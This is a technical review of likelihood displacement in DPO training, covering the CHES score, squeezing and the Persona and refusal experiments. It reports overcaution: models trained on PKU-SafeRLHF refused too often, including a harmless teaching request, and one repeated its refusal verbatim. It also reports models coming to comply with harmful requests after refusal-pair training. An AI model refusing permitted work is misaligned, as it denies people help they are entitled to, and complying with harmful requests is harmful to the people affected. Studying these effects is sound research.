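For longer responses, Theorem 3 keeps the one-token result at the point where the two responses first differ and adds an effect of the output layer, which could only help in the one-token case. Every position in both responses uses the same unembeddings, so training them at one position changes the logits at all the others, and the change is larger where the hidden embeddings are more alike. Let $h^+_k$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token $k$ of the preferred response, and define $h^-_k$ in the same way for the rejected one. The preferred response's log-probability changes more negatively the larger this quantity is:

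$$\sum_{k,\,k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\, \langle h^+_k, h^-_{k'} \rangle \;-\; \sum_{k,\,k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\, \langle h^+_k, h^+_{k'} \rangle$$

When the coefficients are positive, the sum with $\alpha^-$ measures how much lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one. The sum with $\alpha^+$ measures how much raising the probability of each token in the preferred response also raises that of its other tokens.

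Each coefficient lies between −2 and 2 and compares the model's prediction errors at two positions. The error at a position is a vector with a 1 for the actual next token and zeros elsewhere, minus the predicted probabilities. Suppose the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens at both positions. If the same token comes next in both places, both errors are $(0.5, -0.5)$ and the coefficient is 0.5. If different tokens come next, the coefficient is −0.5, and similar hidden embeddings then help raise the preferred response's probability, because lowering one token's probability raises the other's. If the model confidently predicts the right token at either position, the error there is close to zero and so is the coefficient.

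### The CHES score

Razin and colleagues found that on average just over 69% of the coefficients were positive across three models and two datasets. They then replaced every coefficient with 1, which collapses the double sums. If $S^+ = \sum_k h^+_k$ and $S^- = \sum_k h^-_k$ are the summed hidden embeddings of the two responses, what remains is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

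$$\text{CHES}(y^+, y^-) = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \|S^+\|^2$$

Suppose the preferred response's embeddings sum to $(3,1)$, whose squared length is 10. A rejected response with the sum $(4,2)$ gives $14 - 10 = +4$, and one with the sum $(0,2)$ gives $2 - 10 = -8$, so in theory the first pair should give a worse result. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. It also takes much less compute, because scoring a dataset requires one forward pass and no gradients.

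Unlike most measures of similarity, the score depends on which response people preferred. Swapping the labels on the +4 pair changes its score to $14 - 20 = -6$. The score can be used to rank pairs, but its sign doesn't show whether a given preferred response will lose probability, because the score leaves out the one-token terms and the squared lengths of the unembeddings.

Setting every coefficient to 1 is a crude approximation. Nearly a third of the true coefficients are negative, and those for tokens the model predicts confidently are close to zero, yet the score counts these tokens as heavily as uncertain ones. The theory therefore gives only moderate reason to trust the ranking, and most of the evidence for CHES comes from experiments.

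### Does the score predict the drop?

Razin and colleagues scored 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and the human-labelled pairs in AlpacaFarm, using OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For each model and dataset, they picked five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score. They trained a separate copy of the model on each subset with one pass of DPO, then measured how the log-probability of that subset's preferred responses changed.

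In all three models trained on UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores had larger drops, without exception. Preferred responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets and lost a lot in the highest-scoring ones. A random ordering of the five subsets would match the order of the drops one time in 120 for each model. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, and also when IPO replaced DPO.

They ran the same test on edit distance, adjusted for length, because Pal and colleagues had blamed the drop on near-copies in *Smaug*. They also tested the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings, taken at the final position only. Neither measure predicted the drop. In almost every subset chosen by these measures, preferred responses gained probability on average, and the few losses were small.

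The failure of edit distance on UltraFeedback means that it is a poor guide to ordinary preference data. Two answers can share hardly any wording and still have similar summed embeddings. The result doesn't refute the controlled experiments in *Smaug*, where the responses were near-copies. UltraFeedback pairs come from different language models, so even the subset with the smallest edit distances may contain few such pairs. The loose claim, repeated in *DPO-Shift*, that semantic similarity is an important cause is also a poor guide. CHES makes a version of that claim precise enough to test, but similarity inside the model needn't match a reader's sense that two answers mean the same thing.

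The test has two weaknesses. Each model was trained on only one subset, so the results show how similar pairs affect their own preferred responses and one another's, but not how much one such pair lowers the probability of preferred responses in a mixed dataset. The runs also lasted only 16 steps each. The theory describes the rate of change at a single moment, and the hidden embeddings shift during training, so a score computed on the starting model may become less accurate in a longer run.

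### How much of the score is length?

The rejected response tends to be longer than the preferred one in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring pairs. In one of Llama-3-8B's ten highest-scoring pairs, about the cost of building birdhouses, the preferred response has 210 tokens and the rejected one has 425. In one of its ten lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque, and the rejected one has only 16 tokens, which give a title and a confidence level but no recipe.

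The reason is that hidden embeddings in current models mostly point in similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between the two responses' embeddings were positive. In the extreme case where every token has the same embedding $h$, a preferred response of length $T^+$ and a rejected one of length $T^-$ give

$$\text{CHES} = T^+\,(T^- - T^+)\,\|h\|^2$$

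This is positive whenever the rejected response is longer, regardless of content. The birdhouse pair would score about $45{,}000\,\|h\|^2$ and the bisque pair about $-250{,}000\,\|h\|^2$.

Length may itself help cause the drop, because a longer rejected response contributes more tokens to the downward push on probability. But the percentile test compared CHES only with edit distance and last-embedding similarity, not with the difference in length between the two responses. That difference is much simpler to compute and might have predicted the drops nearly as well.

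For choosing training data, Razin and colleagues used a version that divides each sum by its response's length:

$$\overline{\text{CHES}}(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \frac{S^+}{T^+}, \frac{S^-}{T^-} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \frac{S^+}{T^+} \Big\|^2$$

This score is zero when the embeddings are identical, whatever the responses' lengths, so it measures only differences in content. Among pairs of answers to unsafe requests, those with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than those with one of each. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, also lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses.

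The length-normalised score separates harmful pairs from harmless ones less well than the original score did on UltraFeedback. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on all the pairs lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 48.1 units on average, and training on only the lowest-scoring 5% still lowered it by 27.7. The two experiments used different data, models and learning rates, so we can't tell from them how much of the original score's success came from length.

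### The effect of other pairs

A preferred response can also lose probability because of pairs that belong to other prompts. Razin and colleagues work this out for one-token responses, assuming that each prompt occurs once. Consider a pair $(x, y^+, y^-)$ and another pair $(\tilde x, \tilde y^+, \tilde y^-)$ in the same dataset. The other pair changes the log-probability of $y^+$ in proportion to $a\,\langle h_x, h_{\tilde x} \rangle$, where

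$$a = \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^+] - \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^-] + \pi_\theta(\tilde y^- \mid x) - \pi_\theta(\tilde y^+ \mid x)$$

Each indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The inner product of the prompts' embeddings is almost always positive in practice, so the sign of $a$ decides whether the other pair helps or hurts. Suppose people prefer "Yes" to "No" for prompt $x$, and the model currently gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.1, "Sure" 0.2 and "Never" 0.05:

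| Preference in the other pair | $a$ | Effect on "Yes" for prompt $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" over "No" | $1 + 0.1 - 0.6 = 0.5$ | Raises it |
| "No" over "Yes" | $-1 + 0.6 - 0.1 = -0.5$ | Lowers it |
| "Sure" over "Never" | $0.05 - 0.2 = -0.15$ | Lowers it |

Contradictory pairs predictably do harm, and the tweet experiment by Yuan and colleagues contained many of them. The pair that prefers "Sure" to "Never" doesn't contradict anything, but training on it raises the probability of "Sure" both on its own prompt and on prompt $x$, where "Sure" competes with "Yes". The increase carries over to prompt $x$ because the two prompts have similar embeddings.

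In a dataset of $n$ pairs, each pair has a weight of $1/n$ in the average loss. As $n$ grows, each pair has less effect on the probability of its own preferred response, and the combined effect of the other pairs can outweigh it. This fits the artificial problem of Tajwar and colleagues, where displacement appeared only with many prompts. Their result covers many pairs of single tokens, and Theorem 3 covers one pair of long responses. Neither covers the many pairs of long responses that developers train on.

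An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows the same kind of spread in longer responses. One gradient step on a single pair made the preferred response and others with a similar meaning more likely, made the rejected response less likely, and had almost no effect on an unrelated response. They call the effect on similar responses semantic spillover and suggest it as a possible cause of displacement. That seems reasonable, since lowering the probability of one pair's rejected response could also lower that of another pair's preferred response if the two have similar meanings. But the experiment doesn't show displacement itself, because the preferred response became more likely.

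### Close calls and noisy labels

Many developers discard pairs in which the two responses are almost equally good, because they consider the labels unreliable. Some researchers also blame these pairs for displacement. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' quality ratings, which is below one point for about half of the pairs. They drew 5,000 pairs from each group and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. The smaller the gap, the lower the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the more slowly the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses separated.

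They link this to displacement, but win rates and reward margins don't show whether the preferred responses lost probability. Unreliable labels would produce the same pattern. If annotators could easily have chosen the other response, the pair contains little information about what people want, and a model should learn less from it whether or not the preferred response loses probability.

The close pairs were still useful for SFT. Pang, Zhu and colleagues ran DPO on the easier pairs, then SFT on the preferred responses from the 7,387 closest pairs. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4% but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard from 20.4% to 16.6%. The AlpacaEval gain doesn't settle the cause either, because SFT would help under both explanations. It doesn't push down a similar rejected response, and it does little harm when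 the label is wrong, since the two responses in a close pair have similar ratings and both are reasonable examples to imitate.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* uses "noisy" for something else, a pair whose two log-probabilities under the reference model differ by at most 3. If such pairs did much of the damage, DPO should improve without them, but it barely changed. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

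| Starting model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without noisy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 9.71% | 9.41% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.14% | 23.89% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.14% | 4.28% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.59% | 32.92% |

The paper concludes that the gap in log-probability is an imperfect way to find ambiguous pairs and suggests that CHES might separate them better, but doesn't test this. The gap is the difference between two totals and doesn't reflect what the responses contain, so a poem and a recipe can count as a noisy pair if the model assigns them equal probability. Two answers that make the same points can also differ by far more than 3 units just because one is longer. CHES would tend to give that pair a high score if the longer answer was the rejected one.

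## Where does the freed probability go?

When preferred and rejected responses lose probability, it tends to go to outputs that were already likely under the model, or to outputs that become more likely as training moves the model's hidden embeddings to separate the two responses. Both can happen regardless of the output's quality. The CHES score predicts how much probability a preferred response will lose, but not which responses will gain it.

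### Pushing down an unlikely token

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, asked what happens when training does nothing except lower the probability of one token. Their model has a fixed hidden embedding, and only the output layer learns. If the tokens have probabilities $p_i$, one step of size $\eta$ against token $y$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\big(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]\big)$$

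The logit of the rejected token falls by $\eta(1 - p_y)$. The logit of every other token rises by $\eta$ times that token's probability, so the logits of likely tokens rise the most. The softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and tokens whose logits rose by less than the average lose probability.

Take four tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step of size 1:

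| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After pushing down token 4 | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down token 1 instead | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

In the second row, token 4 started with a probability of only 0.01, but token 1 gained 0.10. More than nine tenths of that gain came from tokens 2 and 3, which training wasn't meant to lower. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the token being pushed down always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains.

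What happens to the rest depends on the starting distribution. For a small step, the update rule implies that any other token $i$ gains exactly when

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

In the example, the right side is 0.528, so only token 1 gains. When a few tokens hold most of the probability, the sum of squares is large and fewer tokens gain. The right side is also higher when the rejected token is unlikely. If the model spreads its probability evenly, the right side is zero and all the other tokens gain equally. These results match the trends Ren and Sutherland describe.

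They also simulated the effect with 50 classes. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the others. They then used a distribution in which classes 5 to 11 were fairly likely and the rest very unlikely. Pushing down class 11, the most likely, mostly raised classes 6, 9 and 10. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of around $10^{-5}$, raised class 11 sharply and lowered every other class, including 6, 9 and 10.

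This suggests that the effect should be stronger with off-policy data. Rejected responses sampled from the model itself consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability, while those from people or other models contain more low-probability tokens.

Repeated steps make the concentration worse. A log-probability is a concave function of the logits, so steps that raise it shrink as the token's probability approaches one, but steps that lower it do not shrink as the probability approaches zero. After three steps that lower token 4's log-probability, token 1 has a probability of 0.95, and token 4's logit is still falling by almost a full unit per step. DPO's updates eventually shrink as the margin widens, but by then the probability of the model's most likely token may have risen substantially.

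### When the preferred token cancels the effect

DPO also pushes the preferred token up. If the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text, the upward push changes the logits by $\eta(\mathbb{1}[i = y^+] - p_i)$. Adding this to the downward push on the rejected token cancels the $p_i$ terms and leaves the free-logit case, in which only the two tokens' logits move. With token 2 preferred and token 4 rejected, a step of size 1 gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.523, 0.407, 0.067 and 0.003. The preferred token's probability doubles, and the probability of token 1, the most likely token, falls.

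Razin and colleagues object to the squeezing explanation because of this cancellation. In the setting that Ren and Sutherland analyse, a preferred single token can never lose probability, so squeezing can't fully explain displacement. Ren and Sutherland accept that the pushes cancel when the preceding text is identical, but argue that squeezing still dominates when it is dissimilar. They leave a detailed analysis of the two pushes together to future work.

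In longer responses, the contexts do differ after the first token on which the two responses disagree. A simple calculation shows how the squeezing comes back. Let $s$ be the share of the preferred token's push that reaches the position of the rejected token, which depends on how similar the hidden embeddings are at the two positions. Suppose also that the model predicts the same four probabilities at both. After one step of size 1, the probabilities at the rejected token's position are:

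| Share $s$ | Token 1 (favourite) | Token 2 (preferred) | Token 3 | Token 4 (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.523 | 0.407 | 0.067 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.682 | 0.250 | 0.065 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.760 | 0.178 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

If half of the push arrives, token 2 still gains probability, but if only a fifth arrives, token 2 loses probability and the favourite gains. Hidden embeddings in current models mostly have positive inner products, so some of the push usually arrives, and real cases probably fall between the extremes.

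The table describes the text that follows the rejected response's opening. In this picture, token 2 still gains probability at the preferred token's position. A preferred response loses probability through the output layer only if the pushes from many rejected positions also affect the preferred response's positions and outweigh the upward pushes there.

### Tracking responses in real models

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in two small Qwen1.5 models. They trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they followed the log-probabilities of up to 14 kinds of response, including:

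- the preferred and rejected responses
- rephrasings of each by ChatGPT, some keeping the meaning and others keeping the format but changing the meaning
- preferred responses to other prompts
- random English sentences
- the words of the preferred response in random order

On HH-RLHF, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of the preferred response and its rephrasings, and the rephrasings fell faster. The rejected response fell faster than its own rephrasings, which fell faster than those of the preferred response. One would expect this ordering if raising or lowering the probability of a response does the same to similar text. But the spillover from lowering the rejected response seemed too weak to explain why nearly everything fell so quickly, including text unrelated to the prompt. Responses lost probability much faster under DPO than under SFT at the same learning rate.

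The total log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens did rise, from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The researchers calculated this total by finding the most likely token at each position along the preferred response, at that stage of training, and adding up the log-probabilities. If a typical response had 100 tokens, this rise would take the top token's geometric mean probability from 0.32 to 0.53. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred response itself from −130 to −90.

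Longer SFT before DPO made the tracked responses lose probability faster. This is expected under squeezing, because SFT on the preferred responses makes the model more confident and can leave the rejected response less likely. Training on both responses before DPO, a remedy discussed later, slowed the rise in the top-token total, which is also consistent with squeezing. Across models, the preferred response usually gained probability at first and lost it later, so a short run can end before the decline starts.

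This is good evidence that DPO concentrates the model's predictions, but weaker evidence for squeezing in particular. Squeezing predicts that the gains go to the tokens that were most likely before the update, but the experiment used whichever token was most likely at the time of each measurement. The total could therefore have risen even if a different token had taken over at some position. The total also isn't the log-probability of anything the model would write, because each top token follows the preferred response's text and not the earlier top tokens.

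Ren and Sutherland suggest that the growing confidence could explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after DPO. The most likely next token is often a safe continuation, but a string of such tokens may not make a good answer.

### Moving the hidden embedding

In a full network the hidden embeddings also move, and this can send probability to a token that was neither preferred nor especially likely. Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues covers a single pair of one-token responses, under the same assumptions as their Theorem 1. For any token $z$ other than those two,

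$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) = C\,\big[\langle W_z,\; W_+ - W_- \rangle + b\big]$$

where $C$ is positive and $b$ is the same for every such $z$. The tokens that gain most in log-probability are therefore those whose unembeddings align best with $W_+ - W_-$, the direction in which training moves the hidden embedding. Training the unembeddings changes the log-probabilities of all the other tokens by the same amount, so it affects $b$ but not the ranking.

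Suppose a model should prefer "No" to "Never", and the only other possible answer is "Yes". Let the unembeddings be $(1,1)$ for "No", $(2,1)$ for "Never" and $(-1,1)$ for "Yes". One can read the first coordinate as how negative the word is and the second as how well it answers a yes-or-no question. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(-1,0)$. Each unit step in this direction changes the logits by −1, −2 and +1. With a fixed offset on each token's logit to give the starting probabilities below, and with only the hidden embedding moving, the result is:

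| | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| After one step | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| After two steps | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.86 |

The preference loss falls at every step because "No" goes from 17 to about 126 times as likely as "Never". But both words are negative, and the change that separates them makes the hidden embedding less negative, which favours "Yes".

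Squeezing would have the opposite effect here. One step of size 1 that only pushed down "Never" through the output layer would raise "No", the most likely token, to 0.94 and cut "Yes" to 0.05. A shift to "Yes" must therefore come from movement of the hidden embedding.

The vector $W_+ - W_-$ is the sum of a part along the preferred token's unembedding and a part orthogonal to it. A token can align with the orthogonal part while having little in common with the preferred token. Razin and colleagues found that the orthogonal part was longer in all the models and pairs they report. Since the directions of unembeddings often encode meaning, this helps explain how probability can reach unrelated or opposite words.

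The theorem ranks tokens by their change in log-probability, not by how much probability they gain. A token that rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$ gains more log-probability than "Yes" does in the example, but it would still almost never appear. To take a large share of the freed probability, a token needs to align with the difference and start with a reasonable probability. Tokens that are already likely therefore have an advantage even without squeezing.

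### The Persona experiments

Razin and colleagues tested single-token responses on Persona, a dataset of statements that a model might agree or disagree with. They used 1,000 prompts about whether the ends justify the means, each asking whether the model would make a given statement. After one pass of SFT on one-word answers, they trained the model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten randomly chosen prompts and dropped any run in which the loss rose at some step, leaving at least five.

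The table shows the average size of the largest drop in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, and the notable tokens whose probability rose. Tokens that differ only in capitalization or a leading space count as separate outputs.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Preferred token's fall | Similar tokens that gained | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" | None |
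| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variant of "No" | "Yes" and variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues call this shift benign because the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. When the tokens were similar, some of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning, as the "No" and "Never" example would suggest. They call this shift catastrophic.

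The pattern also appeared with IPO, where training on similar tokens raised the probability of "Yes" and "Sure" in OLMo, "Yeah" and "Sure" in Gemma, and "Maybe" and "Perhaps" in Llama. Without the SFT stage, the pattern was less consistent, and only Gemma shifted notably to the opposite meaning, from "No" to "Yes". The preferred token still lost probability in every case.

The harmful shifts look more temporary in the detailed results than in the table. In OLMo, when "No" was preferred to "Never", "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most probability after five steps in all eight stable runs, with an average increase of 0.40. By step 25 "Yes" was no longer in the top three in any run, and "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. After 100 steps, most of the probability was on two variants of "No".

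After five steps, the harmful shifts were also less common in the larger models. In Gemma, "Yeah" was among the three biggest gainers in one run out of ten, with a gain of 0.13, and "yes" gained only 0.004 in two runs. In Llama, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" each reached the top three in one run out of five, with gains of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.15. By step 25, none of these words was in the top three in either model.

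The size of the fall also depends on where the comparison starts. When OLMo was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 in the first five steps of DPO, then fell, but after 100 steps it was still 0.18 above its initial value. In Gemma ("No" over "Never") and Llama ("Sure" over "Yes"), the preferred token's probability ended more than 0.8 above its initial value. The standard definition compares the model before and after training, so these runs wouldn't count as displacement over the full 100 steps. They do count if the comparison starts at the token's peak, because the loss kept falling while the token lost probability.

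The experiments show that training on two similar words can shift probability to a word with the opposite meaning, but not that the probability stays there. Theorem 2 gives the direction of change at a single moment. Both the unembeddings and the probabilities change during training, so the word that gains the most probability at step 5 may not be the one that gains the most later.

### How the two effects combine

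For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a formula that contains both effects. Let $z$ be any response whose first token differs from the first tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, which also differ from each other. Their Theorem 7 gives

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) = C\Big[b' + \langle W_{z_1},\; W_{y^+_1} - W_{y^-_1} \rangle - \sum_{k,\,k'} \beta^-_{k,k'} \langle h^z_k, h^-_{k'} \rangle + \sum_{k,\,k'} \beta^+_{k,k'} \langle h^z_k, h^+_{k'} \rangle\Big]$$

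Here $h^z_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token $k$ of $z$, and $b'$ is the same for every such $z$. The inner product of unembeddings is the effect from Theorem 2, applied to the first token. The two sums are the effects of the rejected and preferred responses on $z$ through the shared output layer. As in Theorem 3, each coefficient is the inner product of the model's prediction errors at two positions.

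Squeezing is inside the sum for the rejected response. Suppose the next token is $i$ at a position in $z$ and $y$ at a position in the rejected response, and the model predicts the same probabilities $p$ at both. If $i$ and $y$ are different tokens, multiplying out the errors gives

$$-\beta^- = p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2$$

This is positive exactly when $p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$, which is the earlier squeezing condition. The sum for the preferred response has the opposite sign, so the two contributions partly cancel wherever the preferred and rejected responses have similar contexts.

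The two accounts therefore describe different parts of the same update, and both can be right. Squeezing comes from the output layer and matters when the two responses have different contexts. The effect in Theorem 2 comes from changes to the hidden embedding where the responses first differ, and it can raise the probability of a token that was not already the most likely. In the Persona experiments, both tokens follow the same text, so squeezing cancels out and the shift must come from the hidden embedding. In long responses both effects can occur, and it isn't clear which is larger.

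The formula doesn't determine which responses gain the freed probability, because the signs of its coefficients depend on the response $z$. Razin and colleagues say the typical signs are hard to assess and leave open which responses gain the most probability in general.

A direct test would record the next-token probabilities before and after a few DPO steps, then check whether a token's initial probability or its alignment with $W_+ - W_-$ better predicts its gain. The test would take little compute at any one position because the model already computes all of these numbers.

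### What nobody can measure directly

Probability that leaves the pair must go to other responses, and Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking DPO* that experiments confirm this shift. Finding out which other responses gain is much harder.

In a small enough problem, we can track all of the probability. Cho and colleagues used a toy task with four prompts and four possible responses to each, two of which never appeared in the data. Ren (2025) notes in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that a real model has $V^L$ possible responses, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $L$ is the response length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses 200 tokens long, that is about $10^{940}$, too many to compute how the probability of each one changes.

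The responses that researchers track account for almost none of the model's probability, even with a dozen rephrasings included. Nearly all of them could lose probability while the model became more likely to give a good answer in other words. The fall in the probability of ChatGPT's rephrasings doesn't rule this out, because the model might phrase the same answer differently from ChatGPT.

Next-token probabilities are easier to measure, but measuring them along the preferred response covers only text that begins the way that response does. If displacement makes the model diverge from that response early, most of its new answers contain text that these measurements miss. Ren and Sutherland also tried to track the total probability of all but the top tokens, but the values became too small for the computer to represent, so they had to extrapolate part of the curve.

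The remaining option is to sample answers before and after training and sort them into categories. This measures where the probability is without listing every response. With 1,000 independent samples, the estimated share of a category is usually within about three percentage points of the true value. Sampling works well when the categories are clear, such as refusing or complying with a request, but it is harder for open-ended answers that differ in many ways. It also misses rare outputs. If training raises a harmful answer's probability from one in a billion to one in 100,000, a 10,000-fold increase, the answer still has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples.

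## When is the shift harmful, and when is it harmless?

Displacement is benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Both terms apply to one prompt at a time, so displacement in a single training run can be benign on some prompts and catastrophic on others.

The definitions leave out the rejected response, which also loses probability. Suppose every answer is either acceptable or unacceptable, and that the preferred response is acceptable and the rejected one isn't. If the preferred response loses probability $m$, the rejected one loses $n$, and a share $q$ of the freed probability goes to acceptable answers, the chance of an acceptable answer changes by

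$$(m+n)\,q - m$$

The model gets worse if $q$ is below $m/(m+n)$. In outcome B of the toy example, $m = 0.097$ and $n = 0.099$, so the break-even point is close to one half. If 80% of the freed probability goes to acceptable answers, the model's chance of giving one rises by 6 percentage points. If only 10% does, that chance falls by about 8 points. The same displacement can therefore help on a prompt with many good answers and hurt on a prompt with few.

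### Training a model to refuse

To see where the probability went, Razin and colleagues used unsafe requests, because responses to them are easy to sort into refusals and compliance. They took prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests.

Each model generated two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a compliant answer. If both answers were the same type, a reward model picked the preferred one (picking at random gave similar results). Each model was then trained with DPO on its own pairs, using 85% of the prompts and holding out the rest.

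| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops were similar on held-out prompts. In one case, Gemma had refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, and after training it complied. The only aim here was to make the models refuse, so the trade-off with helpfulness that is common in safety training can't explain this result.

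In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Only a minority of pairs can have compared a refusal with a compliant answer. If the paired answers were refusals at the initial refusal rate, Llama's pairs contained 1.49 refusals on average. Pairs with two refusals account for at least 1.40 of that, so at most 9% of the pairs had exactly one. The same calculation for Gemma gives at most 21%. Most of the training pairs therefore contained no information about whether to refuse.

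### Why two refusals can produce compliance

When the preferred and rejected responses are both refusals, both responses that lose probability are acceptable, and the refusal rate changes by $-(m+n)(1-q)$. Lowering the rejected response's probability has no benefit here. At best, the refusal rate stays the same, which happens only if all the freed probability goes to other refusals.

When both responses in a pair are refusals, there is little reason to expect the probability they lose to go to other refusals. Two refusals of the same request tend to share an apology and a reason, and differ in wording or length. What they share largely cancels when training separates them, as it did with "No" and "Never", so the update does little to support refusing in general. Training against the rejected refusal also lowers the probability of similar text, including other refusals. The main alternative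 to refusing is complying, so compliant answers become more likely. Razin and colleagues base this explanation on an analogy with their one-word experiments, and it's less certain for whole responses, where more than one mechanism is at work.

They tested it by training separately on the two kinds of matched pair. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as the explanation predicts. Training only on pairs of compliant answers also lowered it, which is harder to explain. Both responses in these pairs are unacceptable, so lowering their probability should leave the refusal rate unchanged or raise it. The models rarely refused those prompts to begin with, so much of the drop probably came from other prompts.

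Training that raises the probability of a compliant answer may also raise the probability of compliant answers to other prompts. Or refusal may be fragile, so that any large update weakens it unless the data reinforce it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, displacement within the pairs isn't the whole reason refusals fell.

SORRY-Bench also comes with "gold" responses, written by a range of base and safety-trained models and labelled by human raters. Training on these with DPO made the preferred responses more likely and didn't reduce refusals. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the greater difference between the two responses in each pair. When a refusal is preferred to a compliant answer, the model learns partly to favour refusing over complying, and any drop in the probability of the compliant answer improves safety.

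This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because the gold pairs differ from the original ones in who wrote the answers and who labelled them, as well as in how distinct the answers are. It does show that DPO doesn't always weaken refusals. It also suggests that the contrast within a pair can matter more than whether the data are on-policy, since the squeezing effect alone should make responses written by other models cause more trouble.

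### When the unsafe response gains probability

Yuan and colleagues point out that a growing margin also doesn't guarantee that the rejected response becomes less likely. Suppose the preferred, safe answer rises from a probability of 0.10 to 0.60 while the rejected, unsafe one rises from 0.01 to 0.03. With $\beta = 1$, the margin grows from zero to $\log 2$ and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.405, even though the model now gives the unsafe answer three times as often.

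The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses rose together on the Reddit summaries, where the rejected response is a worse summary, not a dangerous answer. How often this happens with safety data is unknown, but it is more likely with losses that give extra weight to the preferred response. A developer who chooses such a loss to prevent displacement should therefore also check that the unsafe responses are becoming less likely.

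### Larger models and other safety data

No published study appears to have repeated the refusal experiment on a larger model or on another set of unsafe prompts. The closest is a comparison by Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, which used eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They first ran SFT on general instructions, then one pass of DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels each response as safe or unsafe.

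Preferred responses became much less likely during DPO (the published curve is for Gemma-2), but the models didn't start complying with harmful requests. DPO was among the best of the tested methods at preventing unsafe answers, though it made the models refuse too often. When asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for teaching, Mistral-12B refused and then repeated the refusal word for word. DPO also made ordinary answers worse and lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

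The two studies may have reached opposite results because their preference pairs differed. Cherednichenko and Klypa paired safe responses with unsafe ones, so the update favoured safe-sounding text, whereas most of the SORRY-Bench pairs lacked this contrast. The studies also used different starting models and responses from different sources, so this is only a plausible explanation.

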